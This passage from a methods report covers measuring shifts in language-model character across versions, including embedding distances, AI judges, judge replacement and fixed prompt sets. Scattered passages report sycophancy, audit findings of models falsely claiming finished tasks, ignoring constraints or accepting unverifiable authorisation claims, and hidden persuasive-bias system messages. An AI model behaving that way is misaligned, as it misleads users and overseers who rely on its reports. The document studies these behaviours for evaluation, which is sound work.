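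The choice of distance had a similar effect. In another comparison, Rauba and colleagues found significant effects for only two of the eight roles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but for all eight with the energy distance. The energy distance based on cosine similarity also separated small changes from large ones, with values of 0.01 for the doctor role and 0.14 for the child role.

The child and the comedian have the largest effects with Jasper, Stella and Kalm, but with Ada the comedian comes fourth. Rauba and colleagues nevertheless consider the pattern quite consistent across encoders and say that these two always have the largest effects. The four encoders Qiao and colleagues tried agreed much better, probably because the task was easier. Ranking 496 pairs of models, some as different as GPT-2 and Claude, doesn't require an encoder to pick up small differences. Two successive versions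 may differ by no more than GPT-3.5 does from GPT-3.5 told to act as a nurse, so an evaluator should choose the encoder and the distance before seeing any results, or report several.

Of the other companies' models compared with GPT-4, only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave significantly different answers. The samples were probably too small to detect the other models' differences.

### What the distance responds to

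The distance between two embedded answers tends to depend more on subject matter than on tone, because most encoders are trained to match texts about the same thing. Suppose two model versions give feedback on a poem. If version A criticises the rhymes and version B criticises the imagery, their answers may be far apart even though both are equally blunt. If A instead writes "This is a good poem" and B writes "This is a magnificent poem", the answers are close together, although B is much more flattering. A piece of advice and its opposite can also lie close together, because they share a topic and most of their words.

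The length, format and language of answers also affect their embeddings. If a new version starts using headings and bullet points, or begins replying in English to questions in Spanish, its embeddings may shift on many prompts. Subtracting the within-version distance doesn't remove these shifts, because they are real differences between the versions. A company may well care about them, but they don't show that the model has become more flattering, more cautious or less honest.

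This makes it hard to interpret the map by Qiao and colleagues as a map of character. Their questions come from tests of ability and give a model little opportunity to flatter anyone or reveal its values. The answers also vary in length. In a sample, the median was 80 tokens, but 4.5% were longer than 512. When one model replies with a single letter and another explains its reasoning, the distance between them may mainly reflect the difference in length. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, released more than two years apart, could be nearest neighbours because they have similar characters or because they answer test questions at similar length. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which, or to learn why Qwen 2.5 72B is an outlier, because the distances alone can't show this.

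A large set of mostly irrelevant prompts also dilutes a real change in character. If flattery can show up on only 5% of the prompts, and the energy distance on those is 3.0, the average over all prompts is 0.15.

Even with well-chosen prompts, the distance may not reflect the trait they were meant to test. In the 2026 paper, Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen model on questions and answers from Yahoo, and half of the copies saw material about politics. Prompts about politics distinguished the two groups best. But prompts on topics that appeared in none of the training material also did better than chance, so training on one subject had affected answers about others. Similarly, an unrelated change in training could shift answers to prompts designed to invite flattery.

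### Getting closer to character

One remedy is to add control prompts, whose answers shouldn't depend on the trait. Bridgeford and Helm simulated 99 members of the US Congress with one small model, whose weights never changed. Before each answer, the model saw two of the member's tweets, chosen from those posted up to a given date. For each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, the researchers asked 100 questions about public health, 100 about politics in general and 100 about sweets and chocolate, and collected 25 answers to each.

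The answers changed over time on all three topics, even sweets. But the largest changes in the public health answers clustered around the first two years of the Covid pandemic. The rank correlation between the size of a change and its closeness to that period was 0.51 for public health, 0.34 for politics and 0.01 for sweets. With only 13 steps between dates, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between public health and politics could easily be chance. The difference between public health and sweets is better evidence, though not conclusive.

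An evaluator could compare versions in a similar way, with requests for feedback as test prompts and requests for simple facts as controls. If the embeddings of both sets of answers move equally far, a general change in length or format probably explains it. A larger move on the feedback prompts would suggest a more specific change. This works only if the general change affects both sets about equally. A version that writes longer feedback but keeps its factual answers just as short would still appear to have changed character.

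Length matching addresses that problem more directly. The evaluator can cut all answers to the same number of words or compare only answers of similar length. Cutting discards the end of an answer, where a model may add warnings or compliments. Selecting by length can bias the result. If the new version writes longer answers when it flatters, keeping only the short ones discards the flattery. Reporting the distance both with and without matching is safer.

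A few lines of code can also strip headings, bullet points and bold type before the answers go to the encoder. More drastically, a language model can rewrite every answer in the same plain style. This helps an evaluator check whether the advice has changed, but it removes warmth and bluntness, which are part of character. Style encoders, by contrast, are trained to place texts by the same author close together even when the topics differ, so they should respond more to manner than to subject. But they may also respond strongly to punctuation and formatting, and they could miss a change in a model's values that doesn't affect its style.

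For a known trait, an evaluator can look for a particular direction among the embeddings instead of measuring distance in all directions. This requires pairs of example answers to the same prompts, one flattering and one plain, with the same content and about the same length. The average embedding of the flattering examples minus the average of the plain ones gives a direction w, and the trait score of a new answer y is

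score(y) = w · e(y) / ‖w‖

where e(y) is the embedding of y and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Unlike a distance, this score has a sign, so it can show whether the new version flatters more or less. Its average difference between two sets of answers from the same version is zero, apart from chance, and the evaluator can use ordinary standard errors and variance components. If the flattering examples are longer than the plain ones, however, w will partly measure length.

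Labelled examples can also help to choose prompts. In the 2026 paper, Helm and colleagues used models with known labels to estimate which prompts best separated the groups, without using information about what the prompts covered. One of their three tasks was detecting system messages that gave a model a hidden persuasive bias, which is close to a question about character. In all three tasks, the prompts estimated to be informative worked better than those estimated to be uninformative. The same was true when the researchers picked the two sets using their knowledge of the task. These results support learning from labelled models, but they don't show that a direction learned this way would measure the same trait in a new version.

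An evaluator can test any of these measures by making deliberate changes. Rauba and colleagues did something similar with medical prompts, making some changes that should alter the recommendation, such as a different cholesterol level, and some that shouldn't, such as a different patient name. They then counted how often their test reported a difference in each case. To test a measure of flattery, the evaluator could ask the old version for more praise in one system message, longer answers in another and bullet points in a third. A usable measure should respond clearly to the first and hardly at all to the other two. If it responds to all three, a difference it shows between versions could come from longer answers alone.

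## Can an AI judge measure a change of character, and what if the judge changes too?

An evaluator can ask a judge, a language model that assesses other models' answers, about a specific trait such as flattery. Unlike a distance between embeddings, the judge's verdict can distinguish an increase in flattery from an increase in bullet points. But judges have their own biases, and companies replace them as often as any other model.

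### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In absolute scoring, the judge reads one answer and rates its flattery, say from 1 to 5. In paired comparison, it reads both versions' answers to the same prompt and picks the more flattering one. Paired comparison seems easier because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across thousands of answers.

Anand found paired comparison much more reliable than absolute scoring. With absolute scores, one judge's reliability could reach only 0.60 to 0.79, however many questions it scored. With paired comparison the limit was 0.986, though that estimate comes from just 11 systems. Better instructions also make absolute scoring more reliable. When Anand replaced a general rubric with one test's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

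Other evidence favours absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges by adding features to answers that judges like but that don't make the answers better. These features reversed about 35% of paired preferences but changed only 9% of absolute scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that paired judgments agree better with people's, but that length and tone sway them more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's absolute scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when comparing the answers in pairs, and on many questions its choice changed when it judged the same pair again.

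These results are compatible, because a single paired verdict can be close to a coin toss while the average over hundreds of prompts is steady. A forced choice magnifies small differences, which helps the judge detect a change in the trait but can also make an unrelated difference look like one. It also doesn't record how large the differences are. If version B is always very slightly warmer than version A, a good judge will pick B every time, just as it would if B were much warmer. Paired comparison is therefore better for detecting whether a trait has moved, while absolute scores are better for checking whether it has moved by at least the smallest meaningful difference.

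### Traits chosen beforehand and traits found in the answers

An evaluator with a fixed list of traits can track those traits across versions but will miss changes in anything else. For example, some OpenAI models began to mention goblins excessively after flawed personality training, and few evaluators would have thought to list that trait.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find traits automatically. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers from two models and proposes scales on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two judges then place each pair on each scale. The program drops a scale if the judges hardly agree about it or if it barely separates the models. It then proposes new scales based on the pairs that the remaining scales failed to tell apart. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the scales predicted which model had written an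 answer with 80% accuracy. In another test, the program rediscovered most of the differences that human annotators had listed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. It missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts, probably because GPT-4o shares that weakness.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the preferred one. A model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and discards those that don't help. To check that the principles carry information, the researchers reversed a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time unaided and 66% with principles drawn from 65 other pairs. To compare two model versions, an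 evaluator can pair their answers and mark the new version's answer instead of the preferred one.

Traits found by automatic discovery are hard to follow over time. When Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues ran VibeCheck on three pairs of models, it returned 21 traits under 19 different names. It is safer to run automatic discovery once, on half of the prompts, then keep the wording of any new trait fixed and measure it on the other half. The evaluator can then add the trait to the permanent list and score older versions on it if their answers still exist.

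### Position and length

Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. In Anand's paired comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. If an evaluator always showed the new version first, an unchanged model would therefore win about 54% of the comparisons. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that swapping the order of the answers reversed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen judge and 12% to 15% from much stronger MiniMax judges.

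The usual remedy for order bias, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends and VibeCheck uses, is to run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdict changes. This gives the same result as averaging the two verdicts. Running each comparison once, with the answers in random order, needs half as many judgments and removes the bias on average, but leaves some extra noise.

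Length is harder to deal with. Yang and colleagues padded answers with a generic, harmless passage and measured a verbosity bias of 55% in the smallest judge and about 13% in the MiniMax judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. To avoid cutting off a closing compliment, the evaluator can instead keep the answers whole and fit

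log-odds that the judge picks B = α + β × ln(length of B / length of A)

Here α describes how often the judge would pick B if the answers were equally long. This adjustment works only if the data include pairs of similar length. Like length matching, it can hide some real flattery, so the evaluator should report the unadjusted result as well. A program can measure length and count emojis and bold type, which costs less than using a judge and avoids such biases.

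### Ten models compared with GPT-4o

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is probably the most detailed published comparison of character across successive commercial models. It gave 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena users to ten ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models and compared each answer with GPT-4o's. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked one answer, both or neither for each of 40 preset traits, which ranged from "uses more emojis" to "agrees with user even if factually incorrect".

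They combine the verdicts into a score called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa, κ, measures agreement beyond chance, here between the judge's picks and a label that always picks the model under test:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.5, because the judge sees the answers in random order. Suppose the judge finds politeness relevant in 300 of 500 pairs, and picks the new model in 210 of them and GPT-4o in 90. Agreement is 70%, κ is 0.4, relevance is 0.6, and strength is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This equals (210 − 90)/500, the share of all pairs in which the judge picks the new model minus the share in which it picks GPT-4o. Strength measures how consistently two models differ, not how far apart their answers are.

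Some of the changes were large. The score for bold and italic type fell from 0.69 for GPT-5 Chat to −0.50 for GPT-5.1 Chat, meaning that GPT-5 Chat used more of it than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Chat used less. The score for complimenting the user's question fell from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro.

To compare the stability of the three families, the researchers took the largest difference between any two models in a family on each trait and averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT figure covers GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.3 Chat. It excludes GPT-4o, which is older than the other models and scores zero on every trait because it is the reference. The Claude figure covers four models (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7), and the Gemini figure covers three (2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and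 3.1 Pro). The largest difference usually grows with the number of models, so the comparison, if anything, makes Claude look less stable relative to the other two families.

The average also depends on which traits are listed, and the traits overlap. Four of them (verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting, and bold and italic type) account for about two fifths of the ChatGPT total. Without them, the figures would be roughly 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.10 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. ChatGPT still changed the most, but much of its lead came from changes in length and formatting.

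### What the intervals cover

Findeis and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 500 verdicts at random from the 500 observed ones, with repeats allowed, recomputed the strength, and did this 10,000 times. The intervals include variation from the choice of prompts and from the randomness of the answers and verdicts. Nobody can separate the two, because each prompt had only one answer from each model and one verdict.

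They don't account for a different judge, system message or day of testing. The researchers never ran a model twice on the same prompt or reworded a prompt. The 500 users phrased their requests in many ways, which gives some protection against a result that depends on one wording. But the study can't show whether a change on a particular request would still appear if the request were reworded.

Not having a same-version baseline matters little when measuring the change in a single strength, because two sets of answers from the same version would differ by zero on average. It matters more for the 0.26 and the 0.13, which are largest differences, because chance always inflates those. Judging by the published intervals, unchanged models would score about 0.03 if their errors were independent. That is a noticeable part of 0.13 but far too little to explain the gap between ChatGPT and the others.

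### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The study's clearest case compares two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the public version in April 2025, an experimental version with a similar name was competing on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders could no longer query the experimental version, but the site's operators had published its answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had their judge compare the two sets of answers.

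| The Arena version … | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means the judge called the Arena version more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. A different choice of prompts or judge is unlikely to overturn a difference that large. The comparison can't show whether different weights or a different system message caused the difference, because only the answers were available.

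The strength for conciseness should be equal and opposite to that for verbosity, but it is only −0.75, probably because the judge marked conciseness as irrelevant more often. In a larger sample from Chatbot Arena, it marked verbosity as relevant in 96% of pairs and conciseness in 47%. A trait can therefore have a low strength because the judge seldom marks it as relevant, even if the models differ whenever it does.

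### A second judge from another family

A Gemini model judging Gemini models may favour them, perhaps because their style resembles its own. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge all the pairs again. On politeness, Gemini Flash gave the Gemini models strengths 0.40 higher on average than Claude Haiku did. But it also gave the ChatGPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, strengths 0.30 higher, so only the remaining 0.10 could be favouritism.

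Averaged over all traits, this remainder was 0.025 for the Gemini models, and Claude Haiku's remainder for the Claude models was 0.016. Both point towards favouritism but are tiny. On individual traits the remainder was larger, typically around 0.1 and in one case 0.54. The researchers can't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or understands a trait differently in a way that happens to suit that family.

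Like a judge's general strictness, a constant preference for a family cancels out when both versions belong to it. But the two judges sometimes disagreed sharply about particular ChatGPT models:

| Trait | Judge | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5.1 Chat | GPT-5.3 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | Gemini Flash | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| | Claude Haiku | 0.22 | −0.85 | −0.68 |
| More confident | Gemini Flash | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
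| | Claude Haiku | −0.18 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| More casual | Gemini Flash | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| | Claude Haiku | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The judges' scores agree almost perfectly on verbosity but not on confidence. Gemini Flash's scores show confidence falling from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.1 Chat, while Claude Haiku's scores for the same answers show it rising steeply. GPT-5.1's answers are much shorter, so one judge may be scoring brevity as confidence while the other scores explicit assertions. Someone would have to read the answers to check this.

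ChatGPT is still the least stable family when Claude Haiku is the judge. Recomputing the figures from Haiku's published scores gives about 0.44 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini are no longer tied, and the size of every figure depends on the judge.

### Do people agree with the judge?

Two of the study's authors labelled 101 pairs on ten traits without seeing the judge's verdicts. When they and the judge, Gemini Flash, both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same answer as the judge 88% of the time on average, as often as the two people agreed with each other. Agreement was 95% for verbosity, 84% for confidence and 64% for factual correctness. The two people found it harder to say whether a trait applied at all. They agreed on this 82% of the time, but much of that agreement was chance, and their average κ was only 0.34.

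This supports using a judge for conspicuous traits. It supports the sycophancy results less, because the ten traits included neither compliments nor agreement with the user. An average of 88% also allows a large error when comparing versions. If the other 12% of verdicts were mistakes that all favoured one version, they would shift the strength by 0.24. An evaluator should therefore have people label pairs from the two versions and check whether the judge's mistakes favour one of them.

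How close a judge comes to human agreement also varies with the task. Yang and colleagues report a κ of 0.75 for their best judge on one set of general comparisons, and 0.92 between people. On a set of technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and people reached 0.56.

### When the judge is replaced

So far the judge has stayed the same, but changing it can drastically change the scores. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, three versions of a judge scored the same eight stored answers out of 10, and their averages were 0, 8 and 10. A new prompt also changes the judge, even if its weights don't change. One test case in *Who Drifted* (2026) keeps the judge's weights and only adds instructions to be stricter and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

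Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied replacement more systematically. They took 348 proposals for machine-learning research, based on conference submissions that human reviewers had assessed, and never changed the texts. Then they had an older and a newer version of three open models score them with the same prompt. They describe a judge's score for a text x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

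where z(x) lists the judge's impressions of the text on several criteria, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its general leniency, and g turns the total into a mark. A new version can differ in any of these.

| Failure | What changes | What the evaluator sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted origin | b | All scores move together | Recalibrate |
| Changed order | w | Some texts overtake others | Score everything again |
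| Lost resolution | g | Most texts get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The main difference between Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.5 as judges was a shifted origin. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient by 0.31 standard deviations on a special set of 48 texts and by 0.33 on a larger pool. If flattery ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations would make an unchanged model appear to change by 0.26 points.

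Gemma's ordering of the proposals changed between versions. On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 across the pool, and the interval included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third of the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. The gap between a typical weak proposal and a typical strong one therefore grew by about 1.2 standard deviations, which the average almost completely hides.

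Mistral Small 3.2 lost its ability to separate texts by score, giving 93% of those in the pool the same one. It had clearly processed the texts, because it wrote a specific justification for each and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Paraphrasing the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version could still tell good computer code from bad. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and subject, so a judge's good record on one task is weak evidence about how it will perform on another.

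Newer judges weren't consistently stricter or more lenient. In later tests, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one. These judges all rated research proposals or code, so the differences may be larger or smaller when judges rate flattery or warmth.

### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors, a small set of fixed texts whose quality is already known. They used 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The old and new judges score every anchor, more than once, which takes about 200 calls. The evaluator then asks:

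1. Can the new judge still tell texts apart? If more than half of its scores are identical, or if sound and flawed texts are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, don't use it.
2. Has the order changed by more than noise? Compute the rank correlation between the old and new judges, and between two passes of each judge. If the first is lower than both of the others, score everything again or keep the old judge.
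3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10% of the texts cross the pass mark, fit a curve on the anchors that converts old scores into new ones.

The researchers set these thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, then tried them on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. They report that the audit correctly prescribed recalibration for both, but this leaves out the second question. On the anchors, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each reached with itself, so their own rule would have required scoring everything again. The gap on the anchors is small, but on 220 other texts the correlation between versions was 0.66, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5 with itself. The correlations for the three open pairs were also below both of their baselines. A change in order therefore appeared in all four pairs where the researchers measured it against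 noise.

Recalibration can't fix that, because a curve gives two texts with the same old score the same new score. For the GPT pair, recalibration reduced disagreement from 33% to 19% about which texts passed. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual texts' scores had moved.

Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a healthy judge if they included both sound and flawed texts. The difference in scores between sound and flawed texts was unreliable by itself, detecting Mistral's collapse in only about half of the resampled sets of anchors. The share of identical scores was a far more reliable sign.

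For a measure of flattery, the anchors could be a dozen answers people rated as flattering, a dozen they rated as plain, and two dozen ordinary ones. Some anchors should come from the newest version, since a judge may handle familiar styles better than new ones.

### Keeping scores comparable over the years

An evaluator tracking a model's character across versions should store each version's answers, prompts and settings, because a provider may withdraw a version, and its answers can't be rescored if only the scores were kept. One frozen judge should then score all the answers. The safest judge is an open model run with a fixed prompt on the evaluator's own machine, since nobody else can alter or retire it.

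If the judge has to be replaced, the old and new judges should both score the stored answers of at least two versions. Suppose that the average flattery ratings are:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Version B | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Someone who scored A with the old judge last year and B with the new judge today would report a rise of 0.8 points. The rise is 0.2 when the old judge scores both versions and 0.5 when the new judge does. Flattery increased on both measures, but by different amounts, so the evaluator should report both figures and have people rate a sample. If the new judge had given B 3.3, the rise would have been 0.2 with either judge, and the new judge's scores would have been 0.3 higher than the old judge's for both versions.

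Rescoring the whole archive is usually affordable. All the new verdicts in Findeis and colleagues' study cost just under $150. Rescoring is also better than using a conversion curve to join the old judge's scores to the new judge's, which should be a last resort for answers that no longer exist.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If K judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

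σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took a majority vote. For the Qwen judges, the correlation between votes (ρ) was between 0.94 and 0.97. At 0.95, five votes would reduce the variance by only 4%, and five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing judges from different families helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Still, Anand found that judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, so two judges from different companies are more informative than two from the same one. The evaluator should publish each judge's result separately, because averaging Gemini Flash's fall in confidence with Claude Haiku's rise would have hidden the disagreement.

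## Which prompts should be kept as a fixed reference set?

Comparing versions over months or years requires a reference prompt set, a fixed set of prompts that every version answers, so that effects the prompts have on all versions cancel out. But a result from 40 fixed prompts applies only to those 40, unless the evaluator drew them from a defined population, such as all the feedback requests users sent in one month.

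### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose a psychologist finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and concludes that the same is true of nouns and verbs in general. The statistics allow for differences between readers but treat the 40 words as if no others existed. A few unusually easy nouns could produce the result, and testing more readers wouldn't reveal the problem. Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies his argument to tests of language models. Haase and colleagues add that treating one answer as typical of a prompt is a similar error.

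*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that researchers were still ignoring the problem decades later. Studies of implicit attitudes, for example, showed people photographs of particular Black and White faces and drew conclusions about the two groups. The paper recommends a mixed model, which treats both the participants and the photographs as samples. The same idea applies when calculating the error of the gap between two model versions, where the prompts can be treated as a random sample.

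In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that the fallacy can raise the false-alarm rate to at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases. Comparisons of model versions can have rates as high. Suppose two versions are equally flattering on average over all requests for feedback, with a version-by-prompt variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.25. An evaluator gives both versions the same 20 prompts, ten times each, and accounts only for the noise between runs. The gap will look significant 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 100 runs per prompt, it will look significant 63% of the time. Most of these results would reflect a real difference on the 20 prompts that doesn't hold for requests for feedback in general.

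A handpicked list of prompts is not a random sample, even if the formula treats the prompts as random. If one researcher wrote them all, the interval applies, at best, to other prompts that researcher might have written.

### Four sources of prompts

Questionnaires are the quickest source of prompts. They have named traits, and an evaluator can compare the results with earlier studies. But they mainly show how a version describes itself, which Contreras found to be almost unrelated to how people rated its answers. Lin recommends scenarios that tie a trait to something observable, such as a choice, though a scenario can still miss the trait. In Lin's example, asking how a highly conscientious person would organise their week mainly tests whether the model follows instructions.

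Benchmark questions, from public tests of ability, are plentiful and already sorted by subject. They can show that a new version answers differently, but few of them would lead it to flatter, refuse or take sides. This is true of the 10,000 questions that Qiao and colleagues used.

Logged conversations show how a version behaves in ordinary use, and OpenAI has used them to forecast how unreleased models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to that message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

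In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and this method had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Predictions based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which the company had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 cases, about as many as guessing would get. A paired test on so few cases gives a p-value of at least 0.06, so the difference could still be due to chance.

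For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The worst forecast put the rate of using web search as a calculator at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, and using conversations with an older model mattered less. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

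Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but some collections of conversations are public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. The predicted rankings of the five models on each kind of misbehaviour had an average correlation of 0.57 with those from real use, which is well above chance but too low to reliably rank two similar versions. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools), because WildChat contains little of it.

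Cleaning the logs changes what they represent. Findeis and colleagues filtered their 500 Chatbot Arena prompts by hand, partly to avoid offensive content and personal information. That is sensible, but we can learn little from their results about how models treat abusive users. Logs also contain few rare situations. If a situation in which a model might hide a mistake occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a set of 500 will probably contain none.

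Written scenarios can supply those situations. Anthropic uses an automated audit to compare its releases. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, the audit runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, and a judge scores the target model's behaviour on about 30 features. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse overall on this audit than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The overall score doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

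When an investigator runs an audit by reacting to each reply, only the scenario descriptions stay fixed. Two versions therefore receive different messages, and changing the investigator could shift the scores, just as changing the judge can. The scores also depend on which scenarios the writers thought of, so the rate of misbehaviour in them isn't the rate in ordinary use.

Logged prompts and test scenarios may rank models more similarly than one would expect. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misaligned behaviour in answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the resulting ranking of 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios. The rank correlation was 0.97. This may be because ordinary chats reveal a broad tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such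 as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Until this is known, it is safer to build the main set from logs, add a block of written scenarios for rare situations, and report results for the two separately.

### Prompts chosen because they separate models

Prompts on which versions differ most work very well for identifying a model. To find out which model an application was running, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for prompts that different versions answer differently, but that any one version answers in much the same way under different system messages and temperatures. They searched about 50 candidates and chose 8 that worked well together. With these, a classifier picked the right model out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

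An evaluator could use such a tool to check whether an alias has moved to a new snapshot, but it would be a poor measure of how much a model's character has changed. One of the most useful questions was "Who created you?" Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly identify themselves as Phi. These answers help tell the models apart but don't measure their warmth or caution.

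Selecting prompts by the size of the gap also exaggerates the typical difference. Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 candidate prompts and runs each of two versions five times on every one. The versions are equally flattering on average, but the true gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. With a run variance of 0.25, noise adds a standard deviation of 0.32 to each measured gap. The evaluator then keeps 50 prompts:

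| Prompts kept | Average gap when chosen | Average gap on new runs | True average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 largest gaps, ignoring direction | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 50 largest increases | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

New runs remove only the part of the exaggeration that comes from sampling noise. The rest remains because the two versions really do differ more on these prompts than on most. An evaluator who kept the 50 prompts with the largest increases in flattery would find a 0.39-point rise however often they repeated the test, even though flattery hadn't risen on average across all the prompts.

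Selecting prompts on which many different models vary is less biased, but it may not help much. In a pilot with 15 systems (models combined with different prompt set-ups), Anand kept the prompts whose scores varied most between systems, and the variance between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958. He cautions that the pilot was small and that the two sets of prompts weren't the same size. In the main study, systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on the selected prompts, compared with about 4% on two popular benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on a third, Arena-Hard. With 30 prompts, the minimum detectable difference was 1.24 points on the selected set and 0.58 to 0.71 on the benchmarks, so the noise had grown along with the differences.

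Testing only on prompts that made the old version fail can make the new version look safer than it is. Suppose both versions give dangerous advice on 5% of prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a set made up of the old version's failures, the rate would seem to fall from 100% to 5%. OpenAI builds tests from real incidents, and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests are good for checking whether a known fault has gone, but they can't show whether new faults have replaced it.

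An evaluator can still choose prompts by subject, before seeing any answers. In 2024, Helm and colleagues tested for fine-tuning on sensitive material, in this case about politics. Ten prompts on politics separated the affected models from the others about as well as 50 prompts on unrelated topics. Similarly, detecting flattery should take fewer requests for feedback than arithmetic questions, and choosing prompts for that reason doesn't favour either version.

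### Building the set

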